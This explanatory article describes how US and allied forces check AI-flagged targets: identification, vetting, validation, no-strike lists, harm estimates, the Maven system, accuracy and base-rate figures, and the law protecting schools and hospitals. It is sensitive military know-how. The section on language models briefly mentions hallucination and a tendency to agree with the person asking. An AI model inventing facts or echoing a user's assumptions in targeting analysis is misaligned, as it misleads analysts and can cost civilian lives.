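# How militaries check for civilians, hospitals and other protected sites after an AI system flags a target

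## The steps from a detection to a strike decision

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, rank the candidates and match each one with a weapon or another response. Programs trained on imagery now do part of the first step by searching drone video and satellite pictures and marking objects that may be military. The company Palantir makes the US military's main system of this kind, the Maven Smart System. People still have to establish what a marked object is, whether the law permits an attack on it, what is nearby and whom an attack would hurt. A commander then has to decide whether to strike. Most of these checks are older than the software, but they drew wide attention in 2026, after a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

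Most of the public material on these checks is American, and most of it is some years old. The governing US manual is Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*. Its current edition dates from 2024, and only holders of a military access card can open it online, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that a later version has replaced. Anyone can download NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance's current edition, but it is intended for commanders and staff running whole operations rather than an analyst assessing a single target.

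### One vehicle, from screen to strike

In a hypothetical case, software analysing drone video draws a box around a long vehicle parked behind a warehouse and labels it a missile launcher. A clinic is 200 metres down the road.

A detection is a machine's output, such as a box drawn on an image, that marks an object in sensor data as a possible member of a class. An analyst receives the image with a location, a time and a label, then examines the image and accepts or rejects the label. Accepting it means only that the analyst agrees the object looks like, for example, a launcher. A decoy also looks like a launcher, and a crane truck under a tarpaulin might too.

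Positive identification requires more than a detection. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing that later became an exhibit in a US court case, defined it as reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and against whom a force may shoot). Combatant commands, the large US military headquarters such as Central Command in the Middle East, set the procedure and the requirements. Evidence can come from observers, electronic signals, the systems friendly forces use to identify themselves, or biometric data. For a missile launcher, it might be radio traffic that matches a known missile unit, or an hour of video in which a crew raises the tube. The record passed to the next step contains the conclusion, the target's coordinates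 and, for a building or a base, an image with the target outlined.

Intelligence agencies then vet the entry by checking that the information behind it is accurate. In the process described in the Joint Staff briefing, the agencies together examine the target's identity, location, function and significance, the civilian or protected objects around it, and what intelligence they would gain or lose from an attack. They then vote and give advice on each target.

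A favourable vote means that the file is sound. In validation, targeting staff consider whether the launcher should be attacked. They check it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and ask whether it still matters within the enemy's wider system. A launcher backed by perfect intelligence can pass vetting but fail validation because it belongs to a force that the rules of engagement put off limits.

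Staff then check the target's surroundings. They compare the target with the no-strike list, the command's approved list of protected sites, and must use the latest version. The clinic should be on the list. If it isn't, the analyst who estimates civilian harm may still catch it, because that job includes checking imagery of the area for protected sites missing from the list.

The same analyst, whom the military trains and certifies for the work, estimates the harm to civilians and protected sites using a method with five increasingly detailed levels. A finding of "low" at a given level supports an attack only under that level's restrictions, which may cover the weapon type and fuse setting. If the available aircraft carries a different weapon from the one assessed, the finding no longer applies.

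A legal adviser reviews the package. In the 2009 briefing, a board that coordinates targets across the force reviews effects and legality as part of its work. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. Which commander decides depends partly on the estimate of civilian casualties. If it exceeds the threshold in the rules of engagement, the target becomes "sensitive", and the decision can go as high as the Secretary of Defense or the President.

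Checking continues after a strike is approved. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for positive identification while staff prepare the target and again before the attack. By the time an aircraft arrives, the launcher may have driven off and a fuel lorry may be standing in its place. The approved file gives the crew a location and a description, but somebody has to check what is there now. After the strike, staff assess its effects, including any collateral damage (the military's term for incidental harm to people and things that are not lawful targets). Their findings feed into the next round of target selection.

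### The law behind the checks, and five questions

The main treaty provisions are Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol, but customary law contains equivalent duties, and the Joint Chiefs' instruction treats them as requirements of the law of war.

Distinction means a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. If the vehicle behind the warehouse is a grain lorry, the force may not attack it, however much it resembles a launcher. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A launcher that has been rusting for years would hardly justify a bomb likely to kill patients in the clinic. The duty of feasible precautions requires the attacker to take practicable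 steps to verify the target and limit civilian harm. If the clinic empties at six and the launcher will stay where it is, the force should wait until after six.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions as those that are practicable given the information reasonably available at the time and all the circumstances, military and humanitarian. The duty to take precautions therefore depends on the time and sensors available. A planner with a month can do more than an aircrew with four minutes, and the law requires more of the planner.

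The instruction boils the US method down to five questions that someone must answer before an attack on any target. In plain words:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or serious hazards, such as a chemical store that could release a toxic cloud, within reach of the weapon?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
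4. If not, how many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to take the decision?

The first question addresses distinction, the question about other weapons mainly addresses precautions, and the last addresses proportionality. The other two are for gathering facts. For the launcher, an analyst would locate the clinic, then check whether a smaller bomb, or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, would keep the clinic out of danger. The analyst would estimate casualties only if no option of this kind worked.

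The last question has two parts. Whether the harm would be excessive is a legal and moral judgement, while whether to pass the decision to a higher authority mostly depends on comparing a number with a threshold. The comparison could easily replace the judgement, but a strike with an expected toll below the threshold can still be disproportionate if it would achieve almost nothing. The method cannot show this because it estimates harm and has no formula for military advantage. The Joint Chiefs also warn analysts and commanders against treating the estimates as ground truth or exact science.

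### Approving a strike and checking its facts

If the launcher turned out to have been a crane truck, a spokesman could truthfully say that a human approved the strike, even if no human had checked whether the vehicle was a launcher.

Approving a strike and checking the facts behind it are different acts, usually performed by different people. The commander who approves the strike works from a package that staff assembled from the earlier steps, and weighs the expected advantage against the expected harm. A commander can do this carefully and still be wrong about what the target is. Checking the facts means going back to the evidence, such as the video, the signals, the date of the last picture, and the reason someone listed the building in a database as a barracks.

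In the US Joint Staff briefing of 2009, the first question on the list is whether "I" can positively identify the object I want to affect. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff version of 2015, it is whether identification "has been established". The Joint Chiefs explain that they changed the wording because identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates harm. That analyst should confirm that somebody has identified the object, and stop the estimate if nobody has.

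This division of labour is sensible, because a specialist in blast and fragments may know nothing about missile units. But confirming that an identification exists is a weaker test than confirming that it is right, and any error carries through to every later product. If the truck was wrongly recorded as a launcher, the distance to the clinic will still be correct and the casualty estimate will be reasonable, but the legal adviser will assess proportionality as if the truck were a launcher.

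In a footnote to the same instruction, the Joint Chiefs write that feedback from operations indicates that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". They give no figures, but they are acknowledging in the manual for their own method that the most common failure occurs before the calculation.

The Joint Chiefs make identification an inherent responsibility of all commanders, observers, attack controllers, weapons operators, intelligence analysts and targeting personnel. This can give six groups a chance to identify the crane truck correctly, but each may assume that another has already checked.

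### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The time available determines how many of those chances staff can use. In deliberate targeting, a force attacks targets that staff have prepared in advance, while in dynamic targeting it attacks targets that it finds, or has to change, during operations. These terms replaced "planned" and "immediate" in the 2007 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60*.

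Deliberate targeting applies whenever there is enough time to put the target into the air tasking order, which schedules air missions, or into some other plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targets with buildings and dynamic targets with vehicles. A launcher can be a deliberate target if analysts have followed it for three weeks, and a command post discovered that morning may be a dynamic one even though it is in a concrete basement.

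The steps for a deliberate target can spread over days, or over years for a fixed site in a standing war plan. This gives agencies time to vet the target, lawyers time to ask questions, and observers time to learn who uses the place and when. But a file that took years to build contains facts that are years old, so the repeat identification and the latest no-strike list matter as much for a building as for a truck. Vetting can also run at an intermediate speed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 instruction on preparing targets, *CJCSI 3370.01B*, set a time limit for "expedited" vetting, though a newer version has since replaced it.

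Dynamic targeting has a shorter sequence of steps. The previous edition of *Joint Targeting* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) lists them as find, fix, track, target and engage, and the 2009 briefing adds assess at the end. A detection belongs to "find". Identification comes mostly under "fix", and the no-strike comparison, the harm estimate and the approval all come under "target". All the legal duties still apply, but people can do less work to meet them, sometimes only a few minutes' worth.

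The harm estimate is the clearest example of a step being compressed. Certified analysts in an operations centre produce a formal estimate. When a fleeting target leaves no time for that, commanders may authorise a field estimate, which is usually spoken and typically comes from an aircrew, a forward observer or a joint terminal attack controller (a soldier or airman who directs aircraft onto targets from the ground). The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it as a degraded mode that creates an opportunity for increased risk. They say that it should use the same reference tables, that at least one person in the approval chain should be a certified analyst, and that someone should write it down for later review. Field estimators typically may not use the fourth of the five levels, a finer analysis that depends on particular fuse settings.

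Under the instruction, nobody should use the estimation method as the sole justification for delaying fire on a lawful target, and the method does not limit self-defence. Both provisions are understandable for troops under attack, but they also mean that the check is the first step to be set aside when time is shortest. Outsiders cannot easily establish how long each step takes in practice, because the detailed US procedures, in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), have restricted distribution.

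Faster detection could give staff more or less time to check each target. If software detects the launcher at dawn rather than at noon, the staff have six more hours to watch it, ask about the clinic and perhaps move the target into the deliberate plan. But if it detects forty launchers at dawn, the same number of analysts will have, on average, only a fortieth of the morning to spend on each.

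## What an AI system passes to the human reviewer

An AI system typically gives the reviewer a location, a class label such as "missile launcher", a confidence score, a time, and the image or video frame that the software analysed. Some packages contain less. From 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find potential Russian targets and sent them to Ukraine as "points of interest", a euphemism meant to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia directly. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, these packages often held an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. On its busiest day the corps sent 267 of them.

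The confidence score is probably the easiest part to misread. A score of 0.9 for "launcher" means that the image closely fits the patterns the model learned from its training pictures. Unless someone has compared the model's scores with known answers in similar terrain and weather, a reviewer can't assume that nine out of ten such labels are right. Shelby Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) writes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. One analyst might therefore approve a label scored 0.7 that another would send back.

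Labels can also be too general. Pierson points out that "tank" is often enough for an analyst studying an enemy's forces, but targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90 because the difference can have operational and legal consequences. More specific labels need good training images, which go out of date when an enemy repaints or disguises its vehicles.

The way an AI system marks objects on the screen affects what the reviewer can see. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson described Maven's first deployment, in Somalia, to Hendrix (2026). The software assessed each video frame separately, so a label flickered on and off as the model found an object in one frame and missed it in the next. The team also had to choose between drawing a box, which leaves the object visible, and a blob, which could hide whatever a person was carrying on one shoulder.

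A detection contains no information about an object's legal status. A camera can record a lorry's shape, but whether the law permits an attack on it depends on who is using it and for what. An overhead picture of a building shows the roof but not the people inside, and it may not reveal that a clinic moved into the ground floor last month.

A strike in Syria in October 2019 shows how much can depend on information that an AI system does not provide. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. Both friends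 died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected the vehicle, but someone still had to find out who was in it.

### Objects, records and people

Some AI systems base their recommendations on images, while others sort records already in a database or score individual people. The reviewer must answer a different question in each case.

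When the system flags an object in imagery, the analyst needs to judge whether the label is correct, and can enlarge the image, call up an earlier one or ask for data from another sensor.

When an AI system passes on a ranked list of records, the reviewer has to determine whether each record is still accurate. A database may hold thousands of sites that people entered over many years, and a program can sort them by military importance or by which aircraft can reach them. Suppose a brigade left its headquarters in 2019 and a college moved in. If nobody updated the entry, the program will put the college near the top of the list, even though it sorted the records correctly. Studying a satellite picture may not reveal the error, since the building hasn't changed. The reviewer needs to know when someone last checked the entry and what evidence they used.

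A score for a person is even harder to check by eye. A program might compare a man's phone contacts and movements with those of known fighters, as Israel's Lavender software reportedly did in Gaza, and give him a score. The reviewer then has to ask whether the phone is his and whether the pattern has an innocent explanation, since a paramedic, for example, may get a lot of calls from fighters. Even a correct finding that the man belongs to an armed group doesn't establish what he does in it or where he is now.

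A single screen can show these products together. An analyst who treats a highly ranked record as a new sensor detection will not check how old it is.

### From a yellow box to an order to strike

The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into military work. The most detailed public description of the system is in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The article draws on public demonstrations, Manson's book and unpublished Palantir documents.

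The platform first gathers data. Central Command's version took in 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Breaking Defense (2025) also lists social media posts and readiness reports from friendly units, and describes an interface in which planners choose which datasets to see.

Computer-vision models then search the imagery, and a yellow box appears on the user's screen around each potential target they find. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes a map that outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. In the launcher example, the analyst should see a yellow box behind the warehouse and a blue outline 200 metres down the road.

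The blue outline is useful because it shows the clinic to the reviewer who is looking at the launcher. But the map can outline only the sites in its data. If nobody has added the clinic to that data, its roof looks like any other, and the reviewer can easily take the missing outline to mean that no protected site is there.

A person reviews and validates the label, which CSIS calls quick and straightforward. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the target and views nearby aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, which an algorithm can propose and rank. The user compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on a sensor feed. CSIS reports that the platform also displays information about civilian populations, but expected civilian harm isn't among the constraints it lists for comparing weapons.

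A request has to go up the chain of command, although the demonstrations make this look like one person's work. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a version of the software that sends the request to whoever can approve it. The exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform included a step for filtering potential targets down to lawful, valid ones. The software can therefore host the checks from the previous section, but having a button marked "validate" doesn't guarantee that anyone has done them.

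Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and chances for error. One mistyped digit in a coordinate can send a bomb to the wrong street. But each transfer also put the target in front of another person, who might have noticed that a supposed launcher was a crane truck. Joining the systems removes the typing errors, but also some of these opportunities to catch a mistake.

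In Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024, Maven's developers identified six points in the decision cycle where a human took part. She told Hendrix that, with Maven, computers were replacing people at three of these points and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

Once staff confirm a target, its data can go straight into the software that controls artillery, according to the Kentucky National Guard. A wrong label can be passed along in the same way. Operators may have little time to learn where labels go wrong. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes plans for an eight-hour standard operator course.

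### What language models add

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, speed up the steps that lead to a decision. They don't find the targets in imagery, which is the job of the models that draw boxes. Manson explained this while discussing the war in Iran in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

The two main uses CSIS describes are answering questions that analysts ask in ordinary language and searching thousands of detections for patterns over time. Other tools work on documents that users upload. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, another company's software detected objects, Maven imported the detections, and an AI assistant answered questions about them. In a second example, the assistant also recommended next steps.

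The reviewer may receive a written summary instead of an image. A box on an image is fairly simple to check because the evidence is inside it. If an AI assistant instead reports three launchers at the warehouse since Monday, the analyst has to find the detections behind that sentence and look at each one. The summary may also leave out that one of them had a confidence score of only 0.55.

Bateman and Manson also discuss the known weaknesses of these models, including hallucination (inventing things), bias and a tendency to agree with the person asking. An analyst who asks "where are the launchers?" has already suggested that there are some. Manson mentions a possible safeguard, asking the model to check its own answer first, but a second answer from the same model is hardly independent evidence.

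An NGA official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) appears to make the same claim when it reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Neither figure measures how many of those targets were correct. GZERO Media also reports that an artillery targeter who used the system had little visibility into why it had flagged a potential target.

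Anthropic's Claude was the language model in Maven until at least the first months of the Iran war. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. CSIS could not establish which model would replace Claude. If the military measured error rates with Claude, it would need to measure them again with the new model.

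### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's productivity comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco reported in August 2024 that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the US war in Iraq that began in 2003. The larger cell was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

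The comparison between the corps's 20 people and the 2,000 in Iraq is decent evidence that software can replace much of the work of collecting, copying and passing on information, but it doesn't show whether 20 people check a target as well as 2,000 did. The corps achieved its result in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the targets in Iraq had civilians living around them. The corps's commander also judged the project by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco deliberately leaves out operational details and publishes no count of wrong identifications for either cell.

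Army leaders also aimed for 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decided alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to reject a target that is obviously a bus, but it isn't enough to learn who uses a building.

### Published accuracy figures

In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The training data leaned towards deserts, and the software did worse in other surroundings. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* attributes the 60 percent figure to Bloomberg, where Manson reported on Maven in 2024. People were still repeating it in 2026.

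So the 60 percent figure describes software from 2024 or earlier. It is also unclear from the summary whether the software found 60 percent of the objects present or whether 60 percent of its labels were right, and these can be very different numbers.

Earlier results were worse. Kraus reports that Maven's first models, which the military took to Somalia at the end of 2017, were wrong more than half the time, although one spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. According to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Unfamiliar terrain therefore doesn't obviously explain the errors.

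A model's accuracy can fall sharply when its surroundings change. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These figures are second-hand and the review doesn't define success, but they fit other accounts. In Ukraine, the first models performed poorly with snow and with tanks, and the Americans had companies retrain them overnight. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises told Probasco that performance fell when the weather changed, and that developers then improved it. A published accuracy figure can therefore be too low once engineers retrain the model, or too high if the unit moves or the weather changes.

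More recent official sources make confident claims but give no numbers. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven has helped military commands by, among other things, improving its models to meet or exceed human performance. Pierson calls the technology mature and says models sometimes outperform people working alone. Both may well be right, given how fast computer vision has improved since 2024. NGA also started a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models (DefenseScoop, 2024). Outsiders would learn more from error rates broken down by object, terrain and weather.

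### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even a good error rate can produce a poor list of targets. Imagine that software searches an area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. It finds 80 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other vehicles. (All these numbers are invented.)

The software correctly flags 80 launchers. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,900 other vehicles, which makes 99 false alarms. The analyst therefore receives 179 flags, of which 80, or about 45 percent, are correct. The software misses another 20 launchers, so the analyst receives no flag for them.

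The false alarms win because other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so a small error rate applied to the large group yields more flags than a high success rate applied to the small one. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Version of the example | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Software finds every launcher | 100 | 99 | 50% |
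| Software wrongly flags 0.1% of other vehicles | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |

Finding every launcher barely improves the list, but cutting the false-alarm rate makes it much more accurate. The last two rows use the same software as the first, yet nearly every flag is right at a crowded missile base and nearly every flag is wrong in a city with few launchers. A commander who saw the software perform well at the base could badly overestimate its accuracy in the city.

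With the original numbers, one could also truthfully say that the software finds 80 percent of launchers, that about 45 percent of its flags are correct, or that it classifies 98.8 percent of all vehicles correctly. The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99 percent. A bare figure like "60 percent" is hard to use without knowing which of these it measures.

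Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence score at which the software flags an object, but then it misses more launchers, so somebody has to decide how bad each kind of error is. The US standards agency does this openly in NIST (2026), a test for software that detects public-safety emergencies in images, by giving misses and false alarms different weights. The test assumes that an emergency is taking place in 1 percent of cases, the same proportion as the launchers here. A false alarm from that software wastes a dispatcher's time, whereas a lorry wrongly flagged as a launcher wastes an analyst's time if the analyst catches the error and may lead to the driver's death if not.

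The volume of real data makes mistakes harder to catch. In May 2025, the director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency was using AI to help sift the millions of detections it received each day (MeriTalk, 2025). Most of these detections presumably play no part in strike decisions, but a second layer of software may already have chosen which ones a person sees.

Human review helps. Suppose the analyst judges 84 percent of the 179 flags correctly, the rate from the 2024 tests, and is equally accurate for launchers and other vehicles. The analyst would then accept 67 of the 80 real launchers and 16 of the 99 false ones. Wrong targets would fall from 55 percent of all flags to about 19 percent of accepted flags.

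That calculation is probably too optimistic, because it treats the analyst's mistakes as unrelated to the software's. A crane truck that a model mistakes for a launcher is likely to be hard for a person to identify too, especially when the person sees the same frame labeled "launcher". The analyst needs evidence from another source, because looking at that frame for longer won't fix the problem.

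## Confirming what the target is and whether it may lawfully be attacked

An analyst who suspects that a flagged missile launcher is really a crane truck has to look for evidence outside the image the software labelled. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept sightings, signals, biometric data and "non-cooperative" techniques for positive identification. Non-cooperative techniques can, for example, recognise an aircraft from its radar echo without any help from its crew.

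Most of these methods are for telling one machine from another and help much less with buildings. Identifying the college in the former brigade headquarters depends on what people do there, so the evidence has to come from watching who goes in, intercepted communications or somebody who knows the street.

The 2009 Joint Staff briefing called for reasonable certainty, but the definitions in the 2015 instruction and in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) list methods of identification without setting a degree of confidence. The combatant commands and the commander of each operation therefore set the standard. The commander issues criteria for identifying targets, which outsiders rarely see. Neither definition mentions labels from computer-vision models, so each command presumably has to decide whether a yellow box from Maven counts as recognising something by sight or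 only as a reason to look.

Staff have to identify the target again before the attack because identifications go out of date. If the launcher drives under a motorway bridge and a long vehicle comes out on the other side, it may be a different vehicle. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, staff who lose track of a target will probably have to establish its identity and position again, and may have to go back to searching for it. Just before firing, and throughout the attack, the force also carries out "combat identification", which means characterising the object accurately enough to support a decision to shoot. For targets planned long in advance, these late steps are a chance to confirm the earlier decisions, change them or call off the strike.

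The analyst who estimates civilian harm must stop if nobody has identified the target, because every later measurement starts from the target's outline. But this safeguard applies only when the rules require an estimate. They don't require one for tank guns and aircraft cannon of up to 105 mm, which leaves identification to the crew and whoever directs their fire.

### When vetting is optional

After positively identifying an object, a military still needs a reliable file on it and a reason to attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) treats vetting the file as an intelligence task and validating the target as an operational and legal one. The public knows the procedure in unusual detail because the 230-page document appeared online shortly after the 2016 election. A Joint Staff spokesman told Popular Science that the staff had not released it (*The Pentagon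 won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*).

A vetting request normally goes to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency. They check nine elements of the file, including the sources behind each claim. Each agency then concurs, concurs with comments, disagrees or abstains. It votes only on whether the description of the target is accurate, as far as its own kind of intelligence can show. For example, an agency that intercepts signals might agree that a building houses a headquarters because it has heard officers calling from there, but its vote would not address whether bombing the building is wise.

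An agency with no relevant intelligence must abstain, so one agency could concur while three abstain. A commander who heard only that nobody had objected might then think that four agencies had confirmed the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff prevent a similar misunderstanding by barring staff from recording a missing reply as an abstention. Staff must instead tell the officer who validates the target that they received no vote from that agency.

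No public US document requires vetting for every target. The 2016 instruction lets commanders skip vetting, but calls this "not recommended" and warns that it may significantly increase their operational risk. Two years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff went further, describing vetting as an optional process for targets that the commander considers at high risk of mischaracterisation or potentially dual-use (serving civilians as well as the enemy's forces). They added that vetting should not be required for every target, because this would strain the agencies and take attention away from the riskiest targets. A vote against a target does not limit the commander's authority to attack it. The restricted 2024 edition may have changed these rules.

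The argument about capacity is reasonable. Agencies normally get ten working days to reply, or at most 48 hours if the command marks the request "expedited" and justifies the urgency. A session should cover about 20 targets. Maven could reportedly process 1,000 targets a day even before it had language models, which would fill 50 sessions. Those sessions would take 500 working days, or about two years, if they were held one after another at the routine pace. The real delay would be much shorter because sessions can overlap and commands can ask for larger batches, but it is still understandable that a commander with a fast system would vet selectively.

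Vetting only the targets at high risk of mischaracterisation depends on someone knowing which ones those are. A file that wrongly describes a college as a headquarters may look ordinary. The commander would then have no particular reason to send it to the agencies, which might be the only ones with a report of students arriving.

Anything that goes on a target list must be validated. A candidate officially becomes a target only when someone with the authority to validate it, typically the operations chief, does so. Staff validate it once for planning and again for an actual attack, so a launcher can be on a list of valid targets for months without anyone having permission to strike it.

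Each command also sets a limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the list, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say it should go through vetting and validation again before it returns. Otherwise, staff should repeat the vetting only if they have observed a significant change in what the place does. The age limit therefore matters most when a change goes unnoticed. If the brigade leaves and no analyst looks at the building again, nothing else in the vetting rules would prompt a second check.

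### What makes an object a military objective

The legal test in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I has two parts. An object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A tank is military by nature. A bridge may qualify as a military objective by location if an armoured column has to cross it. "Purpose" means what the enemy intends to do with an object, and "use" means what the enemy is doing with it now. The requirement of a definite advantage rules out attacks whose benefit is hypothetical, such as destroying a warehouse because the enemy might one day use it.

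The US version of the first part is broader. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's description of protected sites excludes anything that effectively contributes to the enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". Many states and lawyers reject "war-sustaining" because almost any profitable industry helps to sustain a war. An American planner could therefore consider an oil field a lawful target even if its only military significance is the tax it yields, while a European planner could consider the same field a civilian object.

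An ordinary school fails the first part of the test because teaching children contributes nothing to military action, even if some of them may later join the army. If intelligence shows that troops will move in next week, the school could qualify by purpose. This requires evidence of a plan, not just a suspicion that armies tend to use schools.

Suppose a militia stores rockets in the school gymnasium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use this example and conclude that the school loses its protection and becomes a lawful target. That conclusion is slightly hasty, because the second part of the test still applies. If the militia moved the rockets out last night, destroying the gymnasium would achieve very little. If the rockets are still there but pupils arrive every morning, the pupils remain civilians, so an attacker has to weigh their lives against the value of destroying the rockets and consider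 striking at night.

How staff classify the school affects whether anyone counts those pupils. If the school is dual-use, the analyst must prepare a full casualty estimate that includes the civilians inside. If only the militia now uses it, it is an ordinary military target, and damage to the building no longer counts as collateral damage. An analyst who wrongly classifies a half-occupied school as exclusively military would probably leave the people most likely to die out of the estimate.

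A power station is harder to assess because it is useful to nearly everyone. The instruction lists conventional power plants that supply civilians among its less sensitive protected sites, and nuclear plants among the most sensitive. It also names national power infrastructure as a common kind of dual-use target. The commander has to determine the station's predominant function from current intelligence and decide whether it has lost its protection. The rules of engagement may still forbid an attack.

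If the station powers an electric railway that carries ammunition to the front, it makes an effective contribution to military action. Whether cutting the power offers a definite advantage depends on the enemy's alternatives. Planners already ask how much disruption a target can absorb and still function, what reserves the enemy holds, and how soon an attack would have a measurable effect. If the railway has plenty of diesel locomotives, the attack will stop the city's water pumps but not the trains. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell staff to identify such knock-on effects as well as the immediate damage, and to consider which part of a target to hit. Disabling the substation that feeds the railway might stop the ammunition without cutting off the water.

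If the commander validates the power station as a target but wants to limit how forces attack it, the station goes on a restricted target list. Its entry gives the restriction, the reason for it and who may lift it. Sites on this list are lawful targets, so the station has much weaker protection than a hospital on the no-strike list.

### Hospitals, warnings and al-Shifa

A hospital can lose its protection from attack only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and the hospital stays protected unless the warning goes unheeded. These rules appear in Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention for military medical units and Article 19 of the Fourth for civilian hospitals. Treating wounded fighters does not count as a harmful act, and neither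 does keeping small arms that staff have taken from them and not yet handed over.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff quote the warning rule in a footnote but cite only Article 21, although Article 19 governs civilian hospitals. The rule's phrase "in all appropriate cases" leaves some room for emergencies. The US Law of War Manual accepts that troops under heavy fire from a hospital may shoot back in self-defence, since a deadline makes little sense when people are already being killed. That reasoning does not apply to a planned strike on a suspected command post.

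A warning should give the other side a chance to stop misusing the hospital and, if that fails, give the hospital a chance to move its patients. An order to evacuate serves only the second purpose, and some patients may be on ventilators, which makes them hard to move.

Israel and its critics disagreed about most of this at al-Shifa, Gaza's largest hospital, which Israeli troops entered on 15 November 2023. The Israeli military said Hamas ran a command centre in and under the complex. It said it had warned repeatedly that military use endangered the hospital's protection, and that the day before the raid it gave the authorities in Gaza 12 hours to end all such activity. Afterwards it displayed weapons and a tunnel. Hamas and hospital staff denied that fighters used the hospital.

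Just before the raid, Human Rights Watch said that Israel had produced no evidence to justify stripping hospitals of their protection. The World Health Organization had already warned that forcing patients out of hospitals in northern Gaza could amount to a death sentence. In December, the Washington Post found that Israel's published evidence was not enough to show a command centre, and that none of the five hospital buildings Israel had named appeared to connect to the tunnels. US intelligence agencies said in January 2024 that they were confident Hamas had used the complex to command forces, store some weapons and hold a few hostages, and that its fighters had largely left before the Israelis arrived.

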